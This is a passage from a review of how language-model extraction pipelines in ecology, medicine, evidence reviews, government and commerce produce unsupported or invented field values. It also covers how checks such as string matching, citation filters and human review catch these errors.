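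After linking and merging duplicates, 144,402 interactions remained. To test the results, one ecologist annotated 500 random paragraphs and found 327 interactions. The pipeline had found 229 of them and made 27 errors, for a precision of 89.5% (95% confidence interval 83.8–94.2%) and a recall of 70.0% (63.1–76.8%). In the 353 paragraphs that contained no relevant interaction, it never reported one that clearly wasn't there, though the true rate of such errors could still be about 1% given the sample size.

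Keck and colleagues acknowledge that stored knowledge may have influenced the model, especially for well-known interactions. They point out that a record counted as correct only if the paragraph supported it, so a record based on stored knowledge alone would have counted as incorrect. That is a good defence of the finished dataset. The precision figure measures support by the text, unlike the herbarium scores of Guralnick and colleagues.

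This doesn't show that the instruction worked. Keck and colleagues developed the prompt by adjusting it in response to outputs, without systematically comparing versions, so nobody knows what the model would have done without the instruction. They also scored the records only after filtering. At the average rate for the whole run, 500 paragraphs would have produced about 595 raw records, but only 256 remained to be scored. Merging explains part of the difference, and the filter may have removed interactions that the model reported in some of the 353 empty paragraphs.

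The task also did little to induce invented values. Every paragraph contained at least two organism names, and the model could return an empty table if it found no interaction. A form with a required field for the second species would be a harder test. So would paragraphs that name only a genus, since *CLADE* found that models were slightly more likely to name a species when given such text than when given no text. Keck and colleagues don't report separate results for genus-only paragraphs.

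They did measure how stable the output was by running 100 paragraphs 100 times each. If an interaction appears in a share *p* of the runs, the probability that two random runs agree about it is

*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

The average score was 82%, the same as for an interaction that appeared in 90% of the runs. Keck and colleagues suggest treating stable records with more confidence. That would help against random errors, but if a model added the same species from stored knowledge in every run, that record would score 100%.

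Running the same 500 paragraphs again without the instruction would test its effect and cost about 50 cents at the prices Keck and colleagues paid. The test could reuse the ecologist's annotations, which took about six days to make. Most of the work would be scoring the raw records from both versions before the filter removed any.

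## Extraction pipelines in medicine: expanded abbreviations and findings never recorded

A clinical note may use "MR" throughout without spelling it out, because the writer expects colleagues to understand it, whereas a biology paper that mentions "E. alba" has usually given the full name earlier. Clinical notes also omit much of the information needed to fill in a form, and if a model invents a missing value, it may end up in a dataset as a symptom or a cancer stage.

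### Why expanding "MR" is an inference

Mohd Sulaiman, Bulgiba and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning*, had eleven medical graduates mark every abbreviation in 1,102 discharge summaries, mostly from cardiology, and write down what it meant. Of the 33,824 abbreviations they found, 22.6% were ambiguous. Here are three of them:

| Abbreviation | Meanings and number of uses |
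|---|---|
| MR | modified release, of a drug (132); mitral regurgitation, a leaking heart valve (84); mister (31) |
| PR | pulse rate (314); per rectal (20); pulmonary regurgitation (6) |
| MG | milligram (1,069); magnesium (9) |

The letters "MR" alone don't support any of the three meanings. The surrounding words usually make the meaning clear. A drug name before "MR" suggests modified release, and a surname after it suggests "mister". But recognising a drug name takes outside knowledge, so the expansion is a heavy inference by Lamarche and Langlais's definition, even when no doctor would question it.

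"CA" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean cancer or California, as Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) point out in *Diagnosing our datasets*. In the blood test "CA 19-9", it stands for carbohydrate antigen. A model that read this "CA" as cancer would record the test as a diagnosis, even if the result was normal.

High average accuracy can hide such errors. A program that always expanded "MG" to "milligram" would be right 99.2% of the time in the Malaysian notes, but wrong every time "MG" meant magnesium. Always choosing the most common meaning of "MR" would be right only 53% of the time. Physicians misread abbreviations too, and according to Mohd Sulaiman and colleagues, 9–12% of physicians in Malaysia have made wrong diagnoses or given wrong treatment as a result.

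### Verbatim copies, dictionaries and models

An extraction project can handle abbreviations in three ways:

| Policy | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the abbreviation verbatim | the text always supports it | someone must interpret it before searching or counting |
| Expand it from a dictionary | anyone can inspect the possible meanings | a meaning missing from the dictionary can't be chosen |
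| Let a model expand it from context | it can handle unlisted abbreviations | the record doesn't show that the meaning came from stored knowledge |

Only the first policy follows a strict explicit-only rule, but it makes the data harder to use. In the Malaysian notes, a search for "mitral regurgitation" would miss all 84 uses of "MR" with that meaning, and a search for "MR" would also return the 163 uses with other meanings.

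Tang, Verket and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT*, use a dictionary. SNOMED CT is an international list of coded clinical terms, and their software expands abbreviations before matching the text to those terms. It works in three steps:

1. Find an abbreviation that is in the dictionary, such as "HT", and look up its meanings (hypertension and head trauma).
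2. Compare the surrounding text with stored examples of each meaning in use.
3. Choose the meaning with the most similar examples, if the similarity passes a set threshold.

The method expanded 96.1% of abbreviations correctly on CASI, a standard test set that covers relatively few abbreviations. On a harder set, with more than 380 different abbreviations in 302 text snippets, it expanded 64.5% correctly. The software had no stored examples for 59 of these abbreviations and only a few for another 100.

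Both scores come from the lowest threshold, at which the software expands almost everything. A higher threshold makes it leave doubtful abbreviations alone. These figures for the harder set follow from the published results:

| Threshold | Expanded correctly | Expanded wrongly | Left as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64.5% | 34.2% | 1.3% |
| 0.4 | 52.4% | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| 0.5 | 29.5% | 9.3% | 61.2% |
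| 0.6 | 10.0% | 1.7% | 88.3% |

Total accuracy is highest at the lowest threshold because an abbreviation left as written is scored as an error, just like a wrong expansion. In an extraction record, the unexpanded abbreviation is still a supported value that someone can interpret later, so a higher threshold may be better. Similarity is a weak guide to correctness, though. At a threshold of 0.5, the software leaves most abbreviations unexpanded, and about a quarter of the expansions it does make are still wrong.

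The pipeline was built for German notes, but Tang and colleagues tested the expansion step only on English ones. They report that a rival method with 73% accuracy on the harder English set does much worse in German, so their English scores may not hold for German either.

### How accurately models expand abbreviations

Jia and colleagues tested language models on 100 abbreviations and other jargon terms from hospital discharge notes, giving them only enough context to make the intended meaning clear. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded 96% correctly, Llama 3.3 70B 83% and Llama 3.1 8B 64%. On the CASI dataset, Llama 3.3 70B scored 76% and Llama 3.1 8B 64%. All three models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

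Accuracy depended heavily on what the models had learned in training. They did better on abbreviations that often appeared with the right meaning in public training data, but that frequency had little to do with how often doctors used them. Every model except Claude got "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) wrong. The abbreviation occurred 10,766 times in the hospital notes, but it appeared with that meaning in only about 12 documents in one large training collection.

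Each question had one correct expansion, so the test doesn't show whether a model would leave an abbreviation unexpanded if the context didn't settle its meaning. People can also easily miss a wrong expansion. The worked example in the prompt expands a high "creat" to "creatine", but in a clinical note this would normally mean creatinine, a measure of kidney function.

In *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models*, Hier, Carrithers and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to tidy 1,618 neurology notes, which included expanding an average of 15.8 abbreviations per note. They instructed it to resolve ambiguous abbreviations from context and gave the expansion of "MS" to "multiple sclerosis" as an example. Most of the patients had that disease, but "MS" can also mean morphine sulfate or mental status, which neurologists routinely examine, so the example might have encouraged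 the wrong expansion.

The expansions received an average rating of 4.74 out of 5, but GPT-4 helped rate its own work. A closer comparison of 20 notes found no lost clinical content, though this doesn't rule out wrong expansions. Hier and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't resolve an abbreviation if the context is unclear, but their prompt included no instruction for that case.

### Keeping the original beside the expansion

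A record can keep both an abbreviation and its expansion. In *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 Turbo writes each expansion as "Expanded Phrase (ABBR)". For example, "PCI" in a cardiology entry becomes "Percutaneous Coronary Intervention (PCI)". If the expansion is wrong, a reader can still see what the doctor wrote. Hier and colleagues kept both forms only for common abbreviations, although the original is probably most useful for rare ones.

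The Korean hospital entries in this workflow had a median length of 12 characters, so they gave the model little context. The model also received the department and the type of entry, and could search the web if these didn't settle the meaning. If the source is only the letters "PCI", it doesn't support an expansion, but if it is the full hospital record, which includes the department, it might.

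Lee and colleagues tested the whole process of translating, expanding and finding a SNOMED CT code for 2,261 entries, but did not test the expansion step separately. The system's first suggestion was correct for 70.1% of entries, compared with 83.7% for the first code chosen by people working alone and 86.8% for people who could see the suggestions. Lee and colleagues expect the hardest cases to be lower-case abbreviations that look like ordinary words, such as "bid" (twice a day).

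Brackets work for a reader but are awkward for software. Separate fields, like those museums use for verbatim and interpreted data, would suit software better.

### Findings that belong to another field

A model can fill a blank field with information the text gives about something else. Grothey, Odenkirchen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data*, had models extract eleven values from 579 pathology reports on patients whose prostates had been removed because of cancer. One value was lymph node status, for which "pN1" means cancer has reached nearby lymph nodes. The reports may also contain "Pn1", which means cancer has grown along a nerve. When a report gave Pn1 but no lymph node status, the models often returned pN1.

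The codes differ only in capitalization, so some automatic checks would miss the error. The sarcoma pipeline, for example, ignores capitalization when it checks that a quotation appears in the source, so it would match the quotation "pN1" to a report that contains only "Pn1".

An unsupported pN1 from a patient's newest report could also displace a real lymph node status in an older one. Of the 340 patients, 239 had more than one report, and the evaluation used an older report only for values that the newer one didn't mention.

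Grothey and colleagues don't say how often this mistake occurred. They measured hallucinations separately, on ten German reports about patients without cancer. The correct answer for every field in these reports was "Not mentioned".

| Model | Accuracy on cancer reports (English, German) | Invented answers on the ten other reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98%, 97% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97%, 97% | 2% |
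| Llama 3 8B | 91%, 83% | 6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 59%, 65% | substantially higher |
| Llama 2 13B | 48%, 31% | substantially higher |

The test had only 110 answers (ten reports with eleven fields each), so Llama 3 70B's 2% represents about two invented values, and GPT-4's true rate could still be around 3%. The test was also easy in one respect, because a report on a patient without cancer has no Pn1 to confuse with pN1. These rates probably understate how often the models invent values in cancer reports where only a few are missing.

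*Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow at scale* describes a similar mix-up. One letter asked for a clinic visit in three months and gave intervals for two other procedures, but didn't recommend a colonoscopy. GPT-4 Turbo returned three months as the time until the next colonoscopy. In a validation set of 326 notes, the model supplied an unsupported interval for two letters. Asking it to quote the sentence that recommends the colonoscopy might have exposed the error, because the letter had none.

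### Symptoms "implied" by normal readings

In Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025), in *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, a model inferred symptoms from measurements that gave little or no reason to suspect them. The prompt asked for all symptoms mentioned in a hospital note, and for an empty object if there were none. One output included these entries, each marked "not explicitly stated but implied":

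| Symptom listed | Evidence given by the model |
|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | blood oxygen at 100% |
| Chest pain | clear lungs on an X-ray |
| Fever or chills | white cell counts of 12.4 and 13.8 |
| Nausea or vomiting | an order not to eat or drink |

The first two readings are normal. The white cell counts are slightly high and could fit an infection, but they don't establish a fever. Doctors also stop patients from eating for many reasons other than nausea, such as an upcoming operation.

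The model labelled its inferences, so a person could delete them, but a program that kept only the symptom names would lose the labels and record four symptoms the patient may never have had.

The example doesn't show how common such entries are. It comes from one of 218 outputs that got stuck repeating the same text, and a model stuck this way may list things it would otherwise leave out. Neveditsin and colleagues tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but they measured only whether software could read the output, not whether the contents were right.

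### A missing-data rule in breast-cancer records

Meretukov, Grechukhina and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Real-World Evidence from Non-English Electronic Medical Records*, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to extract eight variables from the Russian records of 7,756 breast-cancer patients. To prevent unsupported values, they gave positive and negative examples for each variable in the prompt and set rules to keep absent values blank. Oncologists extracted the same information for 366 patients.

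| Variable | Patients with a value from both | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ki-67 (a measure of cell growth) | 204 | 85.2% |
| Tumour grade | 146 | 88.0% |
| HER2 status | 213 | 92.6% |
| Oestrogen receptor score | 180 | 91.8% |
| Progesterone receptor score | 181 | 91.0% |
| Date of local progression | 4 | 94.8% |
| Date of distant progression | 19 | 88.8% |

Agreement on dates was high because the scoring counted two blanks as a match. For local progression, the model and the oncologists both left the date blank for 346 of the 366 patients. The reported agreement of 94.8% is 347 matches, so they agreed on only one of the 20 patients for whom either had entered a date. For distant progression, they agreed on 11 of 52 such patients.

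Fields that both sides left blank seem to raise the other figures too. The paper reports each percentage beside the number of patients with two values, but the percentages correspond to whole numbers of patients only if the denominator is 366. For the oestrogen receptor, that denominator gives 30 mismatches. When both sides gave a score, the scores were almost identical (weighted kappa 0.997, where 1 is perfect agreement), so in most of the 30 cases one side probably entered a score and the other left the field blank.

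The main disagreement about this variable was therefore whether the record contained a score at all. The study doesn't report whether the model or the oncologists entered the extra scores, so it gives no fabrication or omission rate.

The study also does not show whether the rule worked, because Meretukov and colleagues used one prompt throughout. They say they lacked the resources to compare others. The examples, the rule and the choice of model could each have contributed to the results.

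The clinical analysis included only the 2,347 patients with a value for all five tumour markers. If the model fabricated any values, this filter could have increased their share of the data, because it removes patients when the model misses a value but keeps those whose missing values the model invented.

### Helmets in accident notes

An older study, *Use of Generative AI to Identify Helmet Status* (Burford, Itzkowitz and colleagues, 2024), shows another way to misread missing information. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4 54,569 emergency department notes on injuries involving bicycles, scooters and similar vehicles, and asked it to classify each patient as wearing a helmet, not wearing one, or having no helmet status in the notes. They compared the results with a text search for a long list of phrases they had collected by hand.

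| Prompt | Unknown cases given an answer | Stated cases marked unknown | "No helmet" read as "helmet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 995 of 43,507 | 1 of 11,062 | 4,072 of 5,980 |
| With some example phrases | 0 | 6,674 | 0 |
| With all the search phrases | 30 | 1 | 0 |

With the short prompt, ChatGPT recorded helmet use for notes containing "helmet ns" (not specified) or "?helmet", whereas a careless human coder might take "not stated" to mean "no". It also recorded helmet use for "unhelmeted" and "w/o helmet". A plain search for the word "helmet" would produce this pattern, and ChatGPT may have written such a search instead of reading every note.

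Adding some example phrases to the prompt eliminated the unsupported answers but also turned 60% of the stated cases into unknowns. Adding all the phrases solved both problems on the first day. When Burford and colleagues repeated that prompt in new sessions, three of the four repeats changed about 2,900 patients from "not wearing" to "wearing". The number of unknowns stayed the same, so counting the blanks would not have revealed the change.

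These results say little about current models.

### When the human record is wrong

Comparing a model with human coders shows how often they disagree and on which fields, but not who is right. High agreement between coders is some evidence for their answers, but an average can hide difficult fields. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026), a study of two heart registries, human coders agreed with each other 98% of the time, while the model's accuracy fell from 96% on the simplest type of question to 62% on the most complex. The study didn't record human agreement for each type, so the coders may also have struggled with the complex questions.

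Sometimes the gap between a model's output and a human review is too large for human error to explain. *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared models with a manual review of the charts of 10,659 hospital patients in Calgary. On average across conditions, Llama 3.2 3B found 97% of the cases in the review, but only 40% of the cases it reported were in the review. The model must have added many of the extra cases wrongly, because if they were all real, the reviewers would have missed roughly three cases for every two they recorded.

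In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to fill in research forms from German notes on 100 prostate-cancer patients receiving radiotherapy, and compared the results with forms that hospital staff had completed. For the ten patients in the test set, a medical physicist also checked the staff's entries against the notes and found that about 7.5% needed correction. A perfect model would therefore have scored only about 92.5% against the original forms.

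The unchecked forms also made some correct values look like fabrications. For 24 of the 90 patients in the development set, the staff had left a date blank and the model had entered one. It was the date of the patient's first ECOG score, a rating of how well someone copes with daily life. A check of the notes gave these results:

| What the model entered | Patients |
|---|---|
| The correct date | 14 |
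| A wrong date, although the note gave the right one | 8 |
| A placeholder date, 1 January 1901 | 1 |
| A date, although the note gave none | 1 |

For 23 of the 24 patients, the staff had missed a date that was in the notes. Counting every date the model added as a fabrication would therefore have overstated its errors. But accepting every addition as a staff oversight would have put nine wrong dates and a placeholder into the data, if the last entry is also counted as wrong.

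The checked test set gives a better estimate of the model's own errors. The published percentages correspond to these counts for 395 fields:

| Checked record | Model correct | Model gave a wrong value | Model added a value | Model answered "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a value (354) | 312 | 34 | | 8 |
| Marked "unknown" (31) | 19 | | 12 | |
| Left empty (10) | | | 10 | |

In Nachbar and colleagues' study, the model filled 12 of the 31 fields marked "unknown" (39%) and missed only 8 of the 354 stated values (about 2%). The 39% is a rough estimate because the study had only ten patients. Nachbar and colleagues report the added values as 3% and 2.5% of all fields, which makes them look rare. The model could have abstained, since the prompt told it to enter a default value when it couldn't find the information.

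Most of the added values came from confusing clinical and pathological cancer stages. Doctors estimate the clinical stage from examinations and scans, and determine the pathological stage from tissue removed in surgery. As with pN1 and Pn1, the model put a real finding in the wrong field. Nachbar and colleagues suggest first checking whether the patient has had the prostate removed, since without that operation the pathological stage should normally be blank. The 70-billion-parameter version of the model matched the checked record less often overall (80%, down from 83.8%) and filled more of the fields that the record left empty.

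## Extraction in evidence reviews, government and commerce

A systematic review collects every study that meets set criteria and extracts the same details from each. Reviewers treat a missing detail as a finding. If a trial report doesn't say how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, readers have less reason to trust its result. If a model filled that gap with "computer-generated random numbers" because many trials use them, it would hide the weakness. *From assistant to collaborator*, a review of AI in kidney-failure care, follows an explicit-only rule. Its reviewers recorded absent sample sizes and confidence intervals as "not reported" and excluded those entries from all calculations.

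An invented number can also distort the combined result. Reviewers often pool studies by giving each a weight of 1/SE², where SE is the standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If a paper gives a 95% confidence interval from *L* to *U*, they can estimate SE as (*U* − *L*)/3.92. An invented interval half as wide as the true one would therefore give the study four times its correct weight.

### What leads models to invent trial details

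*Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) is a "living" review, updated as new work appears. The 2025 version covers 117 publications, 17 of them on large language models, but its searches end in August and September 2024, so it doesn't cover any current models.

The review links hallucinations to four features of the source text: missing information, implied information, numerical data and complex descriptions. Implied information often requires only a light inference, such as applying the unit in "10 or 20 mg" to the 10 as well. A trial's total number of participants can be harder to infer, because a reader may have to add up the treatment groups and allow for people who dropped out. Schmidt and colleagues describe human annotators who filled such gaps by inference, which made the answer key less consistent.

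Training can make the problem worse. According to the review, Wadhwa and colleagues (2023) found that models with extra training on randomised trials invented the details expected of a trial when given papers that weren't trials. This fits the theory that models learn to guess when every training example has an answer. The problem could affect many tools, since 112 of the 117 publications developed their methods for randomised trials. Models without extra training also made up participant numbers. The review doesn't report how often each trigger leads to an invented value.

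### Major errors and hallucinations in a public-health review

Public-health reviews draw on many kinds of study besides trials. In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025) used 24 studies of Covid-19 measures, only two of them randomised trials, to test a system built at the UK Health Security Agency. The system splits each paper into pieces, searches for the pieces relevant to a field, and passes only those to Llama 3 70B. Two reviewers compared its answers for 173 fields with an earlier human extraction.

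| Category | Meaning | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | the correct answer | 72 (42%) |
| Minor error | a slight misstatement or gap that doesn't affect the review's results | 48 (28%) |
| Major error | a complete misrepresentation, such as an outcome the study didn't evaluate | 37 (21%) |
| Missing | no value returned, or no relevant text found | 8 (4.6%) |
| Not stated | the paper doesn't give the information | 6 (3.5%) |
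| Hallucination | data from nowhere in the paper | 2 (1.2%) |

The 1.2% understates the number of unsupported values. For the study period, the model sometimes returned the paper's submission or acceptance date. For outcomes and interventions, it sometimes returned ideas from the introduction or discussion that the researchers hadn't tested. These values come from the paper, so they aren't hallucinations by the study's definition, but the paper doesn't support them as answers. Outcomes and interventions accounted for 21 of the 37 major errors.

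The prompts probably caused some of the problems. One instructed the model to describe any relevant subgroups of participants, and the model sometimes inferred subgroups when the paper described none. Another asked for the study's duration, with "10 weeks" as an example, although the human record contained dates. That mismatch may help explain why seven of the eight missing values were in this field. The search step could also be responsible, because it may not have given the model the part of the paper that contained the dates.

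The "not stated" category doesn't give a fabrication rate, because reviewers accepted correct inferences as well as correct reports that the information was absent. An inference could be calling a study "ecological" (one that compares whole populations) when the paper didn't use the word. The published totals imply that reviewers accepted at least five of the six answers, but don't show how many were nulls and how many were inferences.

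### Judging whether a paper contains an answer

*Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature* (Spillias, Ollerhead and colleagues, 2025) measured errors on blank fields more directly. Human reviewers read 33 papers on fisheries run by Pacific island communities and tried to answer 11 questions about each, such as how the community monitors its fish stocks. They found no answer for 26% of the 363 combinations of paper and question.

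In January 2024, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 Turbo and to Elicit, a commercial tool for extracting data from academic papers. They tested GPT-4 Turbo with a single run and with three runs merged into one answer. They report false positives (an answer where the reviewers found none) and false negatives (no answer where the reviewers found one) as shares of all 363 combinations. Dividing the false-positive share by 26% gives an approximate error rate for blank fields, and dividing the false-negative share by 74% gives one for stated fields.

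| Tool | False positives, share of all | False negatives, share of all | Blank fields filled | Stated fields missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, one run | 15% | 21% | 58% | 28% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three runs | 19% | 15% | 73% | 20% |
| Elicit | 27% | near 0% | nearly all | almost none |

Elicit answered all but one of the 363 questions. Its raw agreement with the reviewers was therefore about 73%, higher than GPT-4 Turbo's 63% or 66%, although it showed almost no ability to recognise missing information. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was below 0.10 for both versions of GPT-4 Turbo and below zero for Elicit. Merging three runs probably produced more false positives because a value from any one run was enough to fill the field.

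The evaluators also made mistakes. The team rechecked 56 answers they had flagged and found that 28 were appropriate, often with more detail than the human answer. Another 21 were true but too general, and 7 were based on a misreading of the question. The flagged answers weren't a random sample, so these counts can't be used to correct the error rates in the table.

Spillias and colleagues found all but one of the supporting passages in the papers, and concluded that hallucination was close to zero. But a real passage can still be irrelevant to the question. For a paper on a lagoon in the Solomon Islands, the reviewers found no account of how the community monitored its fishery. Elicit listed interviews, aerial photographs and satellite images, which were the researchers' own methods.

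Spillias and colleagues consider false negatives more serious, because reviewers can filter out false positives later. With Elicit, reviewers would have to find roughly 95 unsupported answers among 362. A wider collection of papers might need more filtering, because the reviewers had already excluded 60 of the original 93 papers that were irrelevant or couldn't be used to answer the questions.

### Newer models and unreported results

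No 2026 study of evidence reviews appears to report how often the newest models fill in unreported items, but a table in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows an estimate from a small sample. In that study, Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the results of IPSOS, a lung-cancer trial, in one step. For ten combinations of treatment and tumour marker, the trial paper gave the median survival time but no confidence interval, which left 20 confidence limits unreported. The model supplied values for 8 of them, a fabrication rate of 40%.

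Four of the eight match the correct median survival times for other groups of patients in the same table, so the model may have put real numbers in the wrong cells. The trial paper also left out response rates for the same groups, but the model didn't invent those. A nearby median may make a missing limit look answerable, as a genus name did for the species in *CLADE*. But this is one trial. Ren and colleagues used it to show why a single model fails before presenting their own system of several models, which they say recovered the whole table correctly.

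Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, tested four models on 24 papers about a possible link between a virus and breast cancer. For each criterion for causation, a model could answer that the paper fulfilled it, refuted it, left it uncertain or didn't examine it. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash too often answered that a paper fulfilled a criterion, even though they could have called it uncertain or unexamined. Hallucinations were rare overall but more common in the two smaller models, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

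Low fabrication counts can mislead when an evaluation doesn't report how many fields should have been left blank. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested models from 2024 on 36 studies of sepsis treatment. In the first run with the basic prompt, ChatGPT-4o fabricated 2 of 504 background details, Claude 3 Sonnet fabricated 1, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fabricated 11. Gemini's 11 is 2% of all the details, but its fabrication rate could be much higher on the fields that should have been left blank.

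Two other 2026 studies don't count unsupported values separately. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, found that 13.4% of extractions were incorrect, 5.3% incomplete and 7.9% missing, but had no category for values the source paper didn't report. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, GPT-5 matched the human record on 85.0% of free-text fields but only 66.0% of multiple-choice fields. Many multiple-choice fields let the model tick several options, and the score would fall both for an extra tick, which would be an unsupported value, and for a missed one. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) has a more useful design because it separately scores whether the model recognises that a paper contains a type of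 data and whether it extracts the right values.

### Flight details changed by a travel agent

Commercial systems often start with data already organized in fields. Hoang's *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, studied a travel agent program in which a language model presents flight-search results to customers. The test used saved results from real searches and a fixed instruction to present them, so the model didn't have to interpret a customer's request. It covered 50 searches under four conditions, for a total of 200 trials.

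The model rewrote the results as formatted text, as JSON, and as JSON under a schema set through the provider's own feature. It preserved 87–89% of field values on average in all three conditions, with no clear difference between them. The errors included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows. A shortened name may be harmless, but a wrong departure time could make someone miss a flight.

The formats differed more on the longest lists of flights. Failures included silently lost rows and a connection that dropped when the output exceeded a limit. Only the provider's schema feature handled these lists, but it took 1.5 times as long.

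In these errors, the model changed a departure time that was in the search results, rather than filling a blank. An escape value wouldn't have helped, because there was a value to report. The fourth condition sent the search results straight to the customer's screen, alongside the model's text. This preserved every value because the model didn't rewrite them, and it was 3.8 times faster than formatted text.

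### The value of Veterans Affairs contracts

In June 2025, the US news organisation ProPublica reported on a tool for finding contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, had finished the first version on his second day on the job. The tool used a language model to extract details such as each contract's total value, then to judge whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could do without. The model gave a value of $34 million for each of about 1,100 contracts, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

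ProPublica also obtained the code and prompts and traced the wrong values to several causes. Sometimes the tool received an outdated version of a contract with a misleadingly large total. Other times, the model took an irrelevant number from the page. The tool also used older models and gave them only the first 10,000 characters (about 2,500 words) of each document. Experts told ProPublica that extracting the values was unnecessary because public databases already had them. As with the flights, software could have copied the correct values without a language model.

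These causes produce different kinds of error. A total from an outdated contract is false, but the text the model received supports it. An irrelevant number is an unsupported value. If a contract gave its value only after the first 10,000 characters, the value was missing from the model's input, as if the field were blank, and the model should have returned null. ProPublica doesn't say how many errors were of each kind. Whatever the cause, the same $34 million in about 1,100 rows should have been as easy to spot as the spike of museum specimens dated 1 January.

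The same limit has appeared in medical research. *Comment on “Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System”* (Challener and O’Horo, 2026) criticises a test of a review tool that read only the first 10,000 characters of each paper. The tool's seven fields, such as theme and place, could easily be filled from an abstract, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it can extract results from the rest of a paper. By contrast, *ReviewPilot* (2026), which asks for verbatim excerpts and page numbers for every field, reads up to 400,000 characters.

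News reports can reveal consequences and failures that nobody thought to test for, but they can't provide an error rate. ProPublica doesn't say how many values the tool extracted correctly, so a rate can't be calculated from the 1,100 errors. A news report also can't show how much each flaw contributed. Measuring that would require rerunning the tool and changing only one thing, such as giving it the full contracts.

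It is also unclear in this case whether wrong values led the department to cancel any contracts. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. Lavingia said that staff later corrected the values and that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it. The department also described several rounds of review. ProPublica later reported that two senators had asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

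One failure occurred after the extraction step. For a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, the model marked every field "not found". When the tool then prompted it to judge whether the department could cancel the contract, the model output yes, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The null markers correctly recorded that the model had no information about the contract, but the next step treated that lack of information as a reason to cancel it.

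## Tests of checks made after extraction

After a model returns a record, a project team can still check it for unsupported values. The checks range from a text search, which takes almost no effort, to having a person reread the source. They compare different things, so they find different errors.

| Check | What it compares | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| String match | value and source text | almost none |
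| Evidence span | the model's quotation and the source text | slightly longer output |
| Support check | value and quotation, with a model as judge | at least one more model call |
| Agreement | two or more extractions | a full extraction for each extra run |
| Confidence score | nothing outside the model's own judgement | from nothing to several model calls |
| Database lookup | value and an outside database | little, if a suitable database exists |
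| Human review | whole record and source text | minutes per record |

### Searching the text for the value

In a string match, software searches the source for the extracted value, ignoring capitalization, spaces and punctuation. For the specimen note that begins "E. alba", this would catch all four unsupported values: "Eucalyptus alba", "Myrtaceae", "Australia" and "1042". It would also reject the correct date, because the note has "14 March 1987" and the record has "1987-03-14". Software can try several date formats, but string matching helps little with yes-or-no fields and many closed lists. For example, a support ticket can justify the value "frustrated" without containing the word.

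*VERDICT* (2026), which describes a system that extracts data on molecules from chemistry papers, found 98.3% of 235 extracted numbers verbatim in the articles, but only 81.4% of 393 compound names. Most of the other names were standardised forms or expanded abbreviations, so a failed match often means that the model reworded something. A successful match doesn't show that a number belongs to the right molecule, because a long article contains many numbers.

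Legal citations suit this kind of check because most have a number and a year. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used DeepSeek V3 to split 328,605 Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and list the citations relevant to each. Their filter keeps a citation if it passes any of three searches:

1. The citation's wording occurs in the judgment.
2. A citation parser gives it the same standard identifier as a reference in the judgment.
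3. Its number occurs in the judgment, with its year within 100 characters.

General legal principles have no number, so the wording of each must appear in the judgment, and the principle must be on a list of 182 that two tax-law experts compiled.

The experts checked 264 citations from 50 judgments and classed 31 as hallucinated. The filter removed 29 of these and only 7 of the 233 valid citations, which cut the hallucination rate from 11.7% to 0.9%. The two hallucinated citations it missed were court rulings whose number and year appeared in the judgment, but the model had named the wrong authority.

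The definition of a hallucination here covers more than invented citations. Twelve of the 31 hallucinations were ordinary legal concepts that appeared in the judgment but that the model had labelled as principles. A text search would have found these in the judgment, so the check against the list of principles must have flagged them. The other 19, or 7.2% of the 264 citations, were absent from the judgment.

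Even after filtering, the experts considered only about 73% of the citations relevant to the issue the model had attached them to. Most of the others were in the judgment, so a string match can't detect that they had no bearing on that issue.

### A real quotation that doesn't support the value

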